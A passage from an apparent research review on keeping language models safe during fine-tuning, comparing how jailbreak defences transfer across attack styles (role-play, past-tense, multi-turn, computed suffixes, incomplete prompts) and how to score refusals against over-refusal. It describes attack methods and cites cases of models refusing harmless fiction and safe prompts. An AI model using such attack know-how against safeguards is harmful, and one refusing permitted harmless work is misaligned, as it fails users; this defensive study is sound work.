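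*The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (Husieva and Alvarez, 2026) seems at first to contradict this. Husieva and Alvarez examined the internal states of three open models during three kinds of multi-turn attack and found that harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones as they went on. Removing the earlier turns or putting the whole conversation into one message generally weakened the separation, which was clearest with the full history.

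Differences in method could explain the disagreement. GradSafe compares the user's messages with a fixed direction learned from single prompts and leaves out the model's replies. Husieva and Alvarez included the replies and learned their clearest direction from conversations. Their harmless conversations were generated on matching topics, and the results of Sheta and colleagues suggest that real ones would be harder to separate from harmful ones. The model's internals may well contain the information that a conversation is harmful, but a detector calibrated on single prompts is a poor way to find it.

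Even with a better detector, the stream would still need multi-turn prompts. Husieva and Alvarez found that the direction for harmfulness was only weakly related to the one that separated successful attacks from failed ones. Consistent with this, Cao and colleagues found that a probe for harmful requests kept working on fine-tuned models that had largely stopped refusing. If a controller relied on such a signal, its reading could stay steady while the model stopped refusing.

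## Whether protection carries over between attack styles

Covering every attack style in the safety validation stream is a lot of work, especially for conversations. If a model refuses all harmful requests through one shared mechanism, a few dozen direct requests might be enough to check that it still works. If refusal depends on wording, each style needs its own prompts.

Research on defences provides a good deal of evidence that training a model to refuse one kind of attack often protects it against others, at least partly. A training controller also depends on whether a falling score in one attack style signals a decline in another, and there is much less evidence on that.

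### A shared mechanism with many triggers

Fine-tuning tends to weaken the step from recognising harm to refusing, which seems to work in much the same way for all requests. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier work traced refusal to a single direction in a model's internal states. Recognising harm depends more on wording, which would explain why models that refused nearly every direct request still answered many of the same requests in the past tense.

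If fine-tuning damages the shared part, refusals should weaken for every attack style, and repairing that part should strengthen them for every style. Training that only teaches the model to recognise certain wordings should help with those wordings and few others.

### Training on plain requests

The best evidence for transfer comes from *ATTENTIONSWITCH* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Its defence learns to turn some of the attention heads (the parts of the model that carry information from one token to another) up or down while the model reads the prompt, without changing the model's weights. It has on the order of 10,000 trainable parameters, compared with billions in the model.

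Obidov and colleagues trained this defence on 15 harmful prompts with refusals and 15 ordinary prompts with helpful answers. They tested it on five open models against nine kinds of attack. The models rejected 96.44% of the attacks when all 15 harmful prompts were plain requests, and 96.58% when the 15 were an equal mixture of plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and requests with a computed suffix.

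Six of the nine attacks are variations on the computed suffix, in which an algorithm searches for a string of tokens to add to the request. Indirect requests and role-play have little in common with these attacks. They are closer to human-written jailbreaks and to PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting a prompt that the target has refused. The table gives the percentage of prompts rejected, averaged over the five models.

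| Harmful training prompts | Plain requests | Human-written jailbreaks | PAIR | All nine attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.4 | 57.2 | 48.9 | 71.2 |
| 15 plain requests | 99.3 | 94.4 | 93.8 | 96.4 |
| 15 human-written jailbreaks | 99.8 | 98.9 | 98.5 | 98.3 |
| 15 with computed suffixes | 99.1 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 97.2 |

Most of the protection gained by training on plain requests carried over to disguised ones. Training on human-written jailbreaks worked even better, including against PAIR, which no training set included. A developer who can fit only a few refusals in the replay buffer might therefore do better with refusals of disguised requests than of plain ones.

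The near tie between 96.44% and 96.58% hides some large differences. DeepSeek-7B rejected 93.2% of human-written jailbreaks after training on plain requests alone, but only 72.8% after training on the mixed set, even though that set contained such jailbreaks. The mixed set made up for this with slightly better results on the computed suffixes, which dominate the average. With only five training examples of each kind, chance could explain part of the difference.

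Attackers who adapted their prompts to the defended models had more success. Against these prompts, models trained on plain requests had an average rejection rate of 85.2%, compared with 59.2% without a defence.

Protection from ordinary fine-tuning may not transfer this cleanly. AttentionSwitch has few parameters, and its target refusals imitate ones the model already gives, so it may work mainly by strengthening an existing mechanism. When Obidov and colleagues instead fine-tuned all the weights on the mixed set of 30 examples, the models rejected 96.1% of attacks but gave helpful answers to only 24.6% of ordinary requests. The high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of transfer.

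### From single messages to conversations

Multi-turn conversations are a harder test of whether protection carries over. In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five open models on 400 single-message harmful requests, each with one safe and one unsafe answer, and then ran seven multi-turn attacks. Attack success rate (ASR) averaged 29.0% with their method and 51.9% with the best competing method for each model, with all methods using the same 400 examples. The table gives ASR in percent for some of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B.

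| Training method | Computed suffixes | Average of seven multi-turn attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.6 | 59.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 25.9 | 60.3 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 15.4 | 58.9 |
| X-Boundary | 12.8 | 60.9 |
| TRACE | 3.3 | 27.1 |

X-Boundary cut the success of computed-suffix attacks by about a third but didn't protect against conversational attacks, while TRACE helped against both. So whether protection carries over between attack styles depends on the training method as well as on how similar the styles are.

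TRACE makes direct use of the model's refusal mechanism. For each token of a safe answer, it compares the model with a copy whose refusal direction has been removed:

rⱼ = log P_model(token j) − log P_copy(token j)

Gⱼ = rⱼ + λ · Gⱼ₊₁

A high rⱼ means the refusal mechanism makes the token more likely. Gⱼ adds a discounted share of the values for later tokens, so the words that lead up to a refusal also get credit. Training gives more weight to tokens with a high Gⱼ. On the unsafe answer, the method lowers the probability of selected tokens and their likely substitutes.

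When Li and colleagues replaced the altered copy with the original model, which makes every rⱼ zero, multi-turn ASR on Llama rose from 27.1% to 42.1%. This suggests that a shared refusal mechanism helps extend the protection to conversations. But the replacement also caused a numerical problem in the method, which may account for some of the rise.

A general increase in refusals doesn't explain the result. By default, TRACE raised Llama's refusal rate on the safe prompts in XSTest from 5.5% to 17.2%. At a milder setting, Llama refused 12.2% of them, and the multi-turn attack success rate was still only 31.3%, compared with 59.3% for a competing method with almost the same over-refusal (11.8%). The protection was far from complete, though. X-Teaming, the most successful of the seven attacks, worked 54.0% of the time on average.

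Li and colleagues also prove a condition under which training on single messages must help in conversations. Take a point in a conversation where the next token could be part of a harmful answer, and pair it with a point in a training example that has the same harmful intent. Suppose training divides the probability of an unsafe token by e^Δ at the training point, and that this probability differs between the two points by a factor of at most e^ε, both before and after training. Then, in the conversation,

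unsafe probability after ≤ e^(2ε − Δ) × unsafe probability before

The factor e^ε is squared because the proof needs the comparison once for the trained model and once for the original. If training makes unsafe tokens ten times less likely and the two points differ by at most a factor of two, unsafe tokens in the conversation become at least 10/2² = 2.5 times less likely. If the points can differ by a factor of four, no reduction is guaranteed, because 4² is more than 10. The guarantee also doesn't cover points in a conversation that have no counterpart in the training data, where the risk can even rise. Applying the guarantee therefore requires measuring how similarly a model treats a plain request and the same request at the end of a long conversation.

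*SaFeR-Steer* is more pessimistic about models that handle images and text, arguing that single-turn safety data are a poor match for use in conversations. One starting model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had a safety score of 56.2 on single-turn tests and 24.7 on multi-turn tests. Training on TIS, a single-turn dataset, raised the single-turn score to 82.5. The paper's own multi-turn training brought the single-turn score to 87.9 but the multi-turn score only to 64.9. The single-turn and multi-turn tests use different prompts and scoring rules, so this 23-point gap is not exact, but a developer can't infer a good multi-turn score from a good single-turn one.

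### From conversations to single messages

Protection carries over unevenly from multi-turn to single-turn attacks. *MUSE* (Yan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained three models to prefer safe answers at risky points in multi-turn attacks, with no single-turn attacks in the training data, then tested them on four single-turn attacks. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent, before and after training.

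| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 9.5 → 0.0 | 22.0 → 0.0 | 19.0 → 2.0 |
| Cipher | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 68.5 → 43.0 |
| Request disguised as code | 27.5 → 26.0 | 59.0 → 48.5 | 35.5 → 31.5 |
| Other languages | 80.0 → 42.5 | 63.5 → 41.0 | 75.0 → 75.5 |

Protection carried over almost completely to PAIR, but on two of the models it barely carried over to requests disguised as code. Translating requests into other languages became much less effective against both Llama models but no less effective against Qwen. Yan and colleagues suggest that Qwen's broader language coverage may explain the difference.

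The training data helps explain the good result on PAIR. Each successful attack in that data ends with the original harmful question, asked outright after the conversation, so fine-tuning trained the models to refuse plain questions as well as to resist gradual escalation.

### Protection that spreads to harmless fiction

CHASE trains an attacker and a defender against each other. The attacker is a language model that rewrites harmful requests without being given jailbreak templates. Its reward is the product of two scores, one for getting past the defender and one for keeping the original intent, so a rewrite that fails at either earns no reward. The defender, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then learns to refuse about 800 plain requests and 800 successful rewrites.

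Markasserithodi and colleagues tested this defender on five attacks that were not used in its training. They measured harm with the StrongREJECT score, which runs from zero for a refusal to one for a fully harmful answer. The average score fell by 43.2%, from 0.479 to 0.272. When they trained the same defender only on prompts from PAIR, a single attack family, the average score fell by 28.6%, about two thirds of the reduction achieved with the more varied rewrites.

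The results behind this average vary widely between attacks. For AutoDAN, which evolves prompts by repeated mutation, the score fell by 51% on one set of requests and 75% on the other. For PAIR, it fell by only 20% to 28%. Translation into languages such as Zulu became slightly less effective on one set, but on the other its score rose from 0.040 to 0.115, which is still low.

Some of the protection came from refusing fiction in general. The CHASE defender complied with only 44.4% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, and with 2 of the 25 set in harmless games or stories. The original Llama model refused only 5.5% of the safe prompts when Li and colleagues tested it. Even so, 27.8% of a standard set of hand-written jailbreaks succeeded against the defender, a result that Markasserithodi and colleagues link to fixed role-play personas. The defender seems to have learned to refuse fictional prompts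 more than to recognise harm in them.

Markasserithodi and colleagues defend this trade-off by arguing that most known jailbreaks use fictional framing. That may be reasonable for a banking assistant, but it would ruin a tool for novelists. The side effect is easy to miss because the defender refused none of 100 ordinary requests from Alpaca. The stream would need to include harmless role-play to catch the same change during fine-tuning.

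### When protection stays with the trained wording

Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, found much less transfer. An incomplete prompt is a harmful request that breaks off mid-sentence, so that the natural continuation begins an answer. They distinguish nine kinds by the type of phrase they end with, such as one that introduces a method, an example or a hypothesis.

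A Llama 3 model was fine-tuned to refuse immediately after three of the nine kinds of attack. Attack success clearly fell for only one of those three. Of the six kinds left out of training, the model did better on one but somewhat worse on most of the others, where more attacks succeeded and it wrote more harmful text before refusing.

Kim and colleagues attribute this to shortcut learning. The model can learn to treat a distinctive final phrase as a signal to refuse, but it can't do the same with a phrase such as "for example", which appears in too many harmless texts. The training was also unnatural because the model had to break off mid-sentence to refuse. Transfer may be easier between ordinary attack styles, which leave the sentence complete.

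The tuned model also improved more on complete requests than on the incomplete ones it had trained on. Validating only on direct requests would therefore have made the training look successful, even though the model became more vulnerable to most of the incomplete prompts left out of training.

### Protection without warning

This mismatch is possible because *transfer of training* differs from *correlation of measurements*. Training transfers from style A to style B if training the model to refuse A also makes it refuse B more often. The measurements are correlated if the refusal rates for A and B rise and fall together during a run. The developer needs transfer when choosing examples for the replay buffer, and correlation when choosing prompts for the validation stream.

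A style can benefit from training on another style that gives no warning of its decline, even if both rely on exactly the same refusal mechanism. Suppose a model refuses whenever

g · h > 1

where h is how harmful the request seems to the model and g is the strength of the shared mechanism. Let h be 3 for direct requests and 1.5 for role-play. At g = 1, the model refuses both. If fine-tuning weakens g to 0.6, the products are 1.8 and 0.9, so the model still refuses every direct request and answers every role-play attack. Replaying direct refusals could bring g back to 1 and restore both. But a controller that checked only direct requests would see no reason to do so.

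In this example, role-play gives early warning for direct requests, but not the other way round. Real models have similar gaps between attack styles. In tests by Obidov and colleagues, Vicuna-13B with no defence added refused 99.6% of plain requests and 52.8% of human-written jailbreaks. The best warning probably comes from styles that the model usually refuses, but not by a wide margin. A style that it hardly ever refuses is of little use, because its refusal rate can barely fall any further.

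An ordinary correlation coefficient is a poor measure of warning value. If ASR drifts upwards in every style as training goes on, any two styles will be strongly correlated, even if one jumps hundreds of steps before the other. A more useful measure is

warning rate = (checks where B has fallen and A triggers the controller) / (checks where B has fallen)

If role-play refusals have dropped by at least ten points at 50 checks, and the score for direct requests would have triggered the controller at 15 of those checks, the warning rate is 30%. The developer should also count how often the direct-request score triggers the controller when role-play refusals have not dropped that much, since a very sensitive trigger would catch every drop.

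### Do styles decline together during fine-tuning?

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, used the most suitable design for testing whether protection carries over between attack styles. They fine-tuned models on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity with LoRA and measured ASR as the amount of training data grew, in most comparisons from 25,000 to 400,000 tokens. They tested five kinds of jailbreak: DAN (a persona without rules), another form of role-play, an instruction to be eager to help, a request for an encyclopedia article, and translation into Zulu. They also measured a baseline without any of these. The study included no multi-turn attacks, so it doesn't show whether results on single prompts give warning of failures in conversations.

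The experiment compared six training objectives. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained on school mathematics, ASR under DAN was similar for all six up to about 50,000 tokens. It then rose fastest for supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, and was lowest for ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning. That term used pairs of safe and unsafe answers, so ORPO was not a purely ordinary fine-tune.

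Average ASR over the jailbreaks also rose fastest for supervised fine-tuning. But this pooled figure can't show whether the styles got worse together.

Averaged over all attacks and all amounts of data, ASR for the mathematics models was 8.5% with supervised fine-tuning and 11.5% with KL regularisation, which penalises departures from the original model. Under DAN, however, KL regularisation had looked safer than supervised fine-tuning as training went on. The other styles may have behaved differently from DAN, or the difference may have arisen at small amounts of data, which count as much as large amounts in the average. Averages are enough for comparing objectives, which is what Vennemeyer and colleagues set out to do. Estimating how well a change under one attack style predicts changes under the others would require comparing the styles within each run.

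Safety training has sometimes made a model better at refusing one style of attack and worse at refusing another. When Obidov and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with LoRA on 60 harmful and 60 harmless examples, rejection of human-written jailbreaks rose from 71.9% to 97.9%, but rejection of plain requests fell from 94.5% to 88.5%. This is an extreme case, because the training also cut the model's score on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge from 53% to 24%, about what guessing would give. The CHASE defender also got worse on one translation test while improving on the other attacks.

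These cases matter for a controller because replay is a form of safety training. The correlation between styles may be fairly high while ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, then drop once the controller starts to add refusals in only some styles. A developer who has measured the correlation only in runs without replay shouldn't assume that it will hold when replay is used.

### Leaving one style out of the stream

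None of these studies used a training controller. To find out what a controller needs, an experimenter could drop role-play from the validation stream, from the replay buffer or from both. This takes four versions of the same fine-tune:

| Validation stream | Replay buffer | Likely reason if role-play ASR is higher than with full coverage |
|---|---|---|
| All styles | All styles | (full coverage) |
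| No role-play | All styles | The other styles gave too little warning |
| All styles | No role-play | Refusals in the other styles gave too little protection |
| No role-play | No role-play | Either or both; this is what happens if a developer overlooks role-play |

The experimenter should fill the gaps with prompts in other styles to keep the stream and the buffer the same size. The final test needs new role-play prompts with new intents, and harmless role-play prompts.

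A fifth version would keep all styles in the buffer but replay a fixed share of safety data, equal to the average share in the run with full coverage. This shows how much the controller's reactions contribute. The part of that benefit that survives without role-play prompts in the stream is

retained benefit = (A_fixed − A_without) / (A_fixed − A_full)

where each A is the ASR on role-play. If it is 25% with a fixed share, 10% with full coverage and 13% without role-play in the stream, the other styles supplied 12/15, or 80%, of the benefit. If A_fixed and A_full are about equal, the ratio means nothing, because reacting to the scores did not help in the first place.

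General instructions like those in Alpaca are a better choice of fine-tuning data than school mathematics, which caused little loss of refusals in the experiments of Cao and colleagues. With mathematics, all five versions would probably look safe, and the experiment would show no difference between them. The experimenter should also record the controller's decisions, because if the data mixture was nearly the same with and without role-play in the stream, the role-play prompts could not have affected the result.

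With ProxyMix, every version except the one with a fixed share would need a newly learned policy. Each policy and its target run together take as much compute as 2.4 ordinary training runs, so the four versions in the table, with three random seeds each, would take as much as about 29 ordinary runs. All four attack styles can share the runs with full coverage, so repeating this for direct, indirect and multi-turn prompts would bring the total to about 94.

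A smaller first experiment is to fine-tune a few models without a controller, save checkpoints and score every attack style on each one. These runs give the warning rate for every pair of styles. If role-play refusals fall while the score for direct requests stays flat, the developer already knows that direct requests can't stand in for role-play in the stream. The larger experiment is worth running mainly for styles that seem to decline together, because the controller's replay could make their scores diverge.

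## Harmless prompts and the combined safety score

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero for direct requests, for role-play and at every turn of a conversation, so adding more attack styles to the safety validation stream doesn't reveal over-refusal. If the stream contains only harmful prompts, its scores can only push a training controller towards more refusals. The task scores may not counteract this. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed refusals to Mistral-7B, its over-refusal rose about fivefold while its code scores stayed the same.

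The stream therefore needs harmless prompts too, and a score that gets worse when the model refuses them.

### How much over-refusal should cost

Shihab and colleagues combine the two rates in ProxyMix's safety score:

S = R − γ · O

R is refusal accuracy, the share of harmful prompts that the model refuses. O is over-refusal, the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, and γ sets the penalty for each of those refusals.

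Take a model with 80% refusal accuracy and 10% over-refusal. If γ is 0.5, it scores 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75, while a model that refuses everything scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.50. If γ is only 0.1, the first model scores 0.79 and the one that refuses everything scores 0.90. They tie when

1 − γ = 0.8 − 0.1γ

which gives γ = 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. Below that, refusing everything is the better strategy. In general, it wins whenever

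γ < (1 − R) / (1 − O)

This threshold rises as the model gets worse. If fine-tuning cuts refusal accuracy to 50% and over-refusal stays at 10%, refusing everything scores higher than the model for any γ below 0.56. A weight that looks safe for the original model can therefore favour blanket refusal once fine-tuning has weakened its refusals, which is when the controller has to repair them. A reasonable default is γ = 1, because refusing everything and answering everything then both score zero, and a model scores above zero only if it refuses harmful prompts more often than harmless ones.

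A controller can also move part of the way towards blanket refusal. Any change that raises R by a and O by b improves the score if a is greater than γ · b. Li and colleagues' TRACE, a training method against multi-turn attacks, provides an example. Between the mildest and strongest settings they tried, average multi-turn ASR on Llama-3.1-8B fell from 31.3% to 23.6%, but refusals of safe prompts rose from 12.2% to 47.5%. ASR therefore improved by 7.7 points while refusals of safe prompts rose by about 35, so the strongest setting would have the higher combined score if γ were below about 0.22 (the same threshold as above, by coincidence).

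### ProxyMix's results on S3

On S3, the sequence that starts with safety data, ProxyMix refused 81.2% of harmful prompts and complied with 88.3% of harmless ones, so its over-refusal was 11.7%. InsCL, the strongest competing method, refused 74.8% of harmful prompts and complied with 87.2% of harmless ones. ProxyMix did better on both measures, so it ranks above InsCL for any non-negative γ. Random replay of 10% of old data complied with slightly more harmless prompts (89.1%) but refused only 58.7% of harmful ones. This is good evidence that ProxyMix's lead on S3 doesn't come from blanket refusal.

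Shihab and colleagues report a safety score of 85.3 for S3, which is higher than their formula allows, and they don't explain why. To reach 85.3, γ would have to be about −0.35, which would reward refusing harmless prompts. They don't give the value of γ. (The 0.99 listed next to a γ in their settings is the reinforcement-learning algorithm's discount on future rewards.) The plain average of the two S3 rates is 84.75, close to 85.3 but not equal, so perhaps the experiments combined the rates in some other way.

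The missing γ value matters more for copying the method than for the ranking. With S3's final figures, a model that refused everything would outscore ProxyMix at any γ below 0.21, and readers can't check whether the reward used a γ below that.

### XSTest and OR-Bench

The measured rate of over-refusal also depends on which harmless prompts the developer chooses. Requests for recipes and holiday plans are nearly useless for measuring it, because a model can answer them all and still refuse any prompt that mentions a knife. CHASE's defender, for example, refused none of 100 ordinary requests but failed to comply with more than half of the safe prompts in XSTest. Models are more likely to refuse matched benign prompts because these share the vocabulary or form of harmful ones.

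*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 harmless prompts written by hand, 25 for each of ten types. The types include words with a second, harmless meaning, figures of speech, violence in video games and questions about historical events. The set also has 200 unsafe prompts, made by changing the safe ones as little as possible. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, becomes "kill a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of the two wrong. The unsafe prompts are necessary because a model that answers everything would otherwise get full marks.

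When XSTest came out, Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%, often by objecting and then answering. Newer models do much better on the set. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper that tested six models, describes the classic over-refusal sets as close to saturated.

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built *OR-Bench* to be a larger and harder set. An open model with few safety restrictions wrote harmful prompts in ten categories, then rewrote each one as five prompts meant to sound harmful but be harmless. Three other models voted on whether the rewritten prompts were harmless. The resulting set has 80,000 prompts, including a hard subset of about 1,000, each refused by at least three leading models. It also has 600 toxic prompts to catch models that answer everything.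 Across 32 models, the rank correlation between refusing toxic prompts and refusing harmless ones was 0.89, so most of the models that looked safer also refused more harmless prompts.

Some of the prompts labelled harmless are probably harmful. In a check against experts, the three voting models wrongly approved 16% of toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the prompts were toxic before the vote, 1.8% would be afterwards. In a set of 80,000, that is about 1,400 prompts, more than the hard subset contains. The true number may be lower, but mislabelled prompts would tend to end up in the hard subset, because it consists of prompts that good models refused. A developer should read the hard prompts before penalising a model for refusing them.

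For a validation stream, harmless prompts that the starting model almost always answers can be more useful than hard ones, because a later refusal is a clear sign of change. In Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiments, the original Mistral model refused only 4.8% of XSTest's safe prompts, and this rose to 28.0% after one kind of replay. The original Llama model already refused 72.4% of the OR-Bench hard prompts they used, which left little room for an increase.

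### Harmless prompts in every attack style

Neither set contains harmless role-play or conversations. Every XSTest prompt is a single sentence, and Cui and colleagues told their rewriting model to avoid fictional and theoretical framing, because it kept turning crimes into film scenes. Yet fiction is where a model that has learned to refuse role-play attacks is most likely to go wrong. Each style in the stream needs its own harmless counterpart, as in these versions of the sick note example:

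| Style | Harmful prompt | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A sick note in a doctor's name for an employee who has seen no doctor | A letter in the employee's own name that reports an illness |
| Indirect, past tense | How office workers used to forge notes that passed inspection | What happened to office workers whose employers caught them |
| Role-play | A clerk who sells fake notes, asked for one | The same clerk, asked what it was like to get caught |
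| Multi-turn | Questions about real notes, then a sample, then a version for a real clinic | The same questions, then a checklist for a personnel office that verifies notes |

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) uses a stricter version of this design. Each harmful request has a harmless twin with the same topic, grammatical form and output format, and both appear with and without the same role-play introduction. Comparing the harmless twins' refusal rates with and without the introduction shows how much it adds to over-refusal. If a model refuses 5% of the harmless twins on their own and 45% with the introduction, the introduction accounts for the 40-percentage-point increase, since nothing else has changed.

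Some models often refuse harmless role-play. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, tested four models on 340 harmless prompts, 35 of which were role-plays, such as one about a mage who kills through dreams. Qwen2-VL fully or partly refused 57% of the role-plays but 27% of the whole set, and DeepSeek-Coder refused 43% of the role-plays and 21% of the whole set. Of the two stronger general models, Llama-3.3 refused 9% of the role-plays and DeepSeek-R1 refused none.

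Long harmless conversations are harder to get right. Yuan and colleagues also wrote 30 scenarios with 20 prompts each, all harmless within their scenario. DeepSeek-R1, the best of the four models, fully complied with 70% of prompts over the first five turns and 56% over all twenty, or about 51% over the last fifteen. But the models received the scenario description only at the first turn, and after that they got just the new prompt and up to four of their own previous replies. Many of these prompts are harmful outside their scenario, so some of the later refusals may have been sensible. A developer's harmless conversations should always include the full history.

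Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), whose defence against multi-turn attacks is also called *TRACE*, describe a way to build such conversations. They took 600 harmless but alarming prompts from OR-Bench, made each one the user's last message, and generated up to three earlier exchanges leading up to it. The resulting conversations escalate like an attack but end in a request that the model should grant. Training on these along with real attacks cut average multi-turn ASR on Llama-3.1-8B from 74.9% to 14.5%, and compliance on two sets of harmless prompts stayed at about 93%. With the best competing defence, ASR was 31.4% and the model complied with only 44% and 62% of the prompts in those two sets. So strong protection doesn't have to make a model refuse more harmless single prompts. The results don't show how often the model breaks off a harmless conversation, because both sets contain only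 single prompts.

In another kind of harmless conversation, the user asks something that sounds harmful and then explains its harmless purpose. When *Useless but Safe?* (2026) simulated such conversations, fourteen models met only 10.5% to 37.6% of the user's legitimate need in their first reply, but 37.0% to 75.2% after clarification. A stream that scores only the first reply would miss this improvement. But attackers also lie about their purpose, which was one of the most effective persuasion techniques in the SORRY-Bench tests. Clarified conversations therefore need harmful counterparts, in which the explanation sounds innocent but a full answer would still do harm.

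### What replay does to both rates

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado ran their three tasks (code, German summaries and science questions) on Llama-3-8B as well as Mistral-7B, in all six possible orders, with 5,000 examples per task. Without replay, average ASR rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama. Every sequence ended above its starting level, but Llama's final ASR ranged from 19.6% to 52.1% depending on the order. When science questions came first, they raised Llama's ASR only to 10.4%, while the two sequences that ended with them had an average final ASR of 47.7%.

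The replay buffer held 500 examples from WildJailbreak, which made up one in eleven of the examples in each task. Of these, 350 were plain harmful prompts with refusals and 150 were harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks, with helpful answers. The builder kept only harmful prompts that the original model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Training then minimised

task loss + β · (loss on the stored answers) + α · (squared distance from the original model's output scores)

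where the last two terms apply to the replayed prompts. *Supervised replay* sets β to 1 and α to 0, so the model learns the stored answers. *Distillation* does the reverse and keeps the model's output scores close to those of the original. A third version uses both. The table gives percentages averaged over three of the six orders, which is why the ASR without replay differs a little from the averages above.

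| Model | Training | ASR | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Original model | 52.1 | 4.8 | 13.0 |
| Mistral | No replay | 69.6 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistral | Supervised replay | 1.0 | 28.0 | 66.4 |
| Mistral | Distillation | 46.7 | 7.9 | 18.1 |
| Mistral | Both | 7.1 | 17.3 | 60.5 |
| Llama | Original model | 5.8 | 4.8 | 72.4 |
| Llama | No replay | 38.3 | 3.5 | 11.1 |
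| Llama | Supervised replay | 1.2 | 24.9 | 77.2 |
| Llama | Distillation | 4.9 | 4.5 | 74.9 |
| Llama | Both | 1.4 | 10.5 | 72.3 |

Supervised replay nearly eliminated harmful answers on both models but caused a lot of over-refusal. Distillation left both models mostly unchanged. This was a good result for Llama, which started out fairly safe, but a poor one for Mistral.

Whether supervised replay beats distillation on Mistral depends on the harmless set. If every answer that wasn't harmful counts as a correct refusal and γ is 1, distillation scores 35.2 and supervised replay 32.6 with the OR-Bench prompts. With XSTest, distillation scores 45.4 and supervised replay 71.0. A controller could therefore rank the same two training runs in opposite orders, depending on which set was in its stream.

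Including more harmless examples in the buffer reduced over-refusal but raised ASR. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared the 70:30 buffer with an even split on Mistral, for two task orders. With the even split, over-refusal on OR-Bench fell from 58.8% to 48.0% in one order and from 64.6% to 50.0% in the other, while ASR rose from 8.3% to 13.8% and from 6.7% to 7.9%, respectively. Over-refusal was still several times its original level, and two runs are too few to establish a best ratio.

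The harmful tests in this study were fixed, direct requests, so the low ASRs don't show that the models were safe against role-play, indirect requests or conversations. These attacks are especially worth testing because every refusal in the buffer followed a plain prompt, and every helpful answer followed a prompt that looked like a jailbreak. A model could learn from this to refuse plain questions on dangerous subjects and comply with elaborate ones. That would help explain the high over-refusal on XSTest and OR-Bench, whose prompts are mostly plain, and it could leave the model more open to disguised attacks. A safer buffer would contain both harmful and harmless prompts in each form.

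### Training only on disguised attacks

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) ran into the opposite problem in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct answer 5,000 harmful jailbreak-style prompts 64 times each and kept the 2,388 that produced both safe and harmful answers. They then fine-tuned one version of the model on the hardest half of these prompts and another on a random half, pairing the prompts with the model's own safe answers.

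ASR on WildJailbreak fell from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%, but refusal of harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, and reached 90–94% on a smaller 3-billion-parameter model. Refusal of plain harmless prompts also rose, from 4.5% to 32–36% on the larger model. Training on the same number of ordinary harmless prompts raised refusal of the jailbreak-like ones by only 8 to 10 points, so most of the increase came from the harmful examples. A controller that adds more role-play refusals every time role-play ASR rises would be applying a milder version of this training.

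Gupta and colleagues then alternated the harmful examples with harmless ones that look like jailbreaks. This reduced refusal of such prompts to 30–51% on the larger model, but raised the WildJailbreak ASR to between 5.1% and 7.9%. They argue that plain harmless prompts would not have worked as well because they don't resemble the prompts the model wrongly refuses. This is plausible, but they didn't train a comparison model with plain harmless prompts mixed in.

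### Two rates for each style

A combined score can go up while safety gets worse. With γ = 1 and the OR-Bench prompts, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's original Llama model scores 94.2 − 72.4 = 21.8. After fine-tuning without replay, it scores 61.7 − 11.1 = 50.6, although its ASR has risen from 5.8% to 38.3%. The model has become less cautious with both harmful and harmless prompts, and the drop in over-refusal outweighs the loss of safety in the score. A controller that tracked only the combined score would treat this as a large improvement.

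Pooling the styles makes the problem worse. Suppose a stream has four styles of equal size, one of them role-play, and the model refuses 80% of harmful and 10% of harmless prompts in each. After some replay, it refuses all the harmful role-play prompts and 70% of the harmless ones, and nothing else changes. The pooled refusal rates rise to 85% for harmful prompts and 25% for harmless ones. With γ = 0.3, the combined score rises from 77 to 77.5, though the model has become nearly useless for role-play. Scoring role-play separately doesn't help when γ is this low, because its score rises from 77 to 79.

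The developer should therefore report refusal accuracy and over-refusal separately for every style, and name the harmless set behind each figure. ProxyMix needs a single number to learn from, but the developer can still set a limit on each rate and reject any policy or checkpoint that breaks one. The developer can also use the separate rates to decide what to replay. If a model starts to refuse harmless role-plays, the buffer needs more of them, with helpful answers. If it also starts to answer harmful ones, it is getting worse at telling the two apart, and matched pairs are probably the best examples to add.

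## Sample size, scoring and separation from the final test

A safety validation stream that reports two rates for each of four attack styles produces eight numbers at every check, each from only some of the prompts. In a stratum of 50 prompts, one changed answer moves the rate by two percentage points. The developer needs to know how large a change must be to distinguish it from noise, and whether a good final score would be similar on other prompts.

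### How many prompts a stratum needs

Suppose a model fails on a share p of all prompts of some kind, where a failure is a harmful answer or, for harmless prompts, a refusal. If the developer tests it on n independent prompts, the measured rate will be within

1.96 · √(p · (1 − p) / n)

of the true rate about 95% of the time. With 50 prompts and a true failure rate of 10%, this margin is about 8 points, nearly as large as the rate itself. Halving the margin takes four times as many prompts, so 200 prompts still leave a margin of about 4 points.

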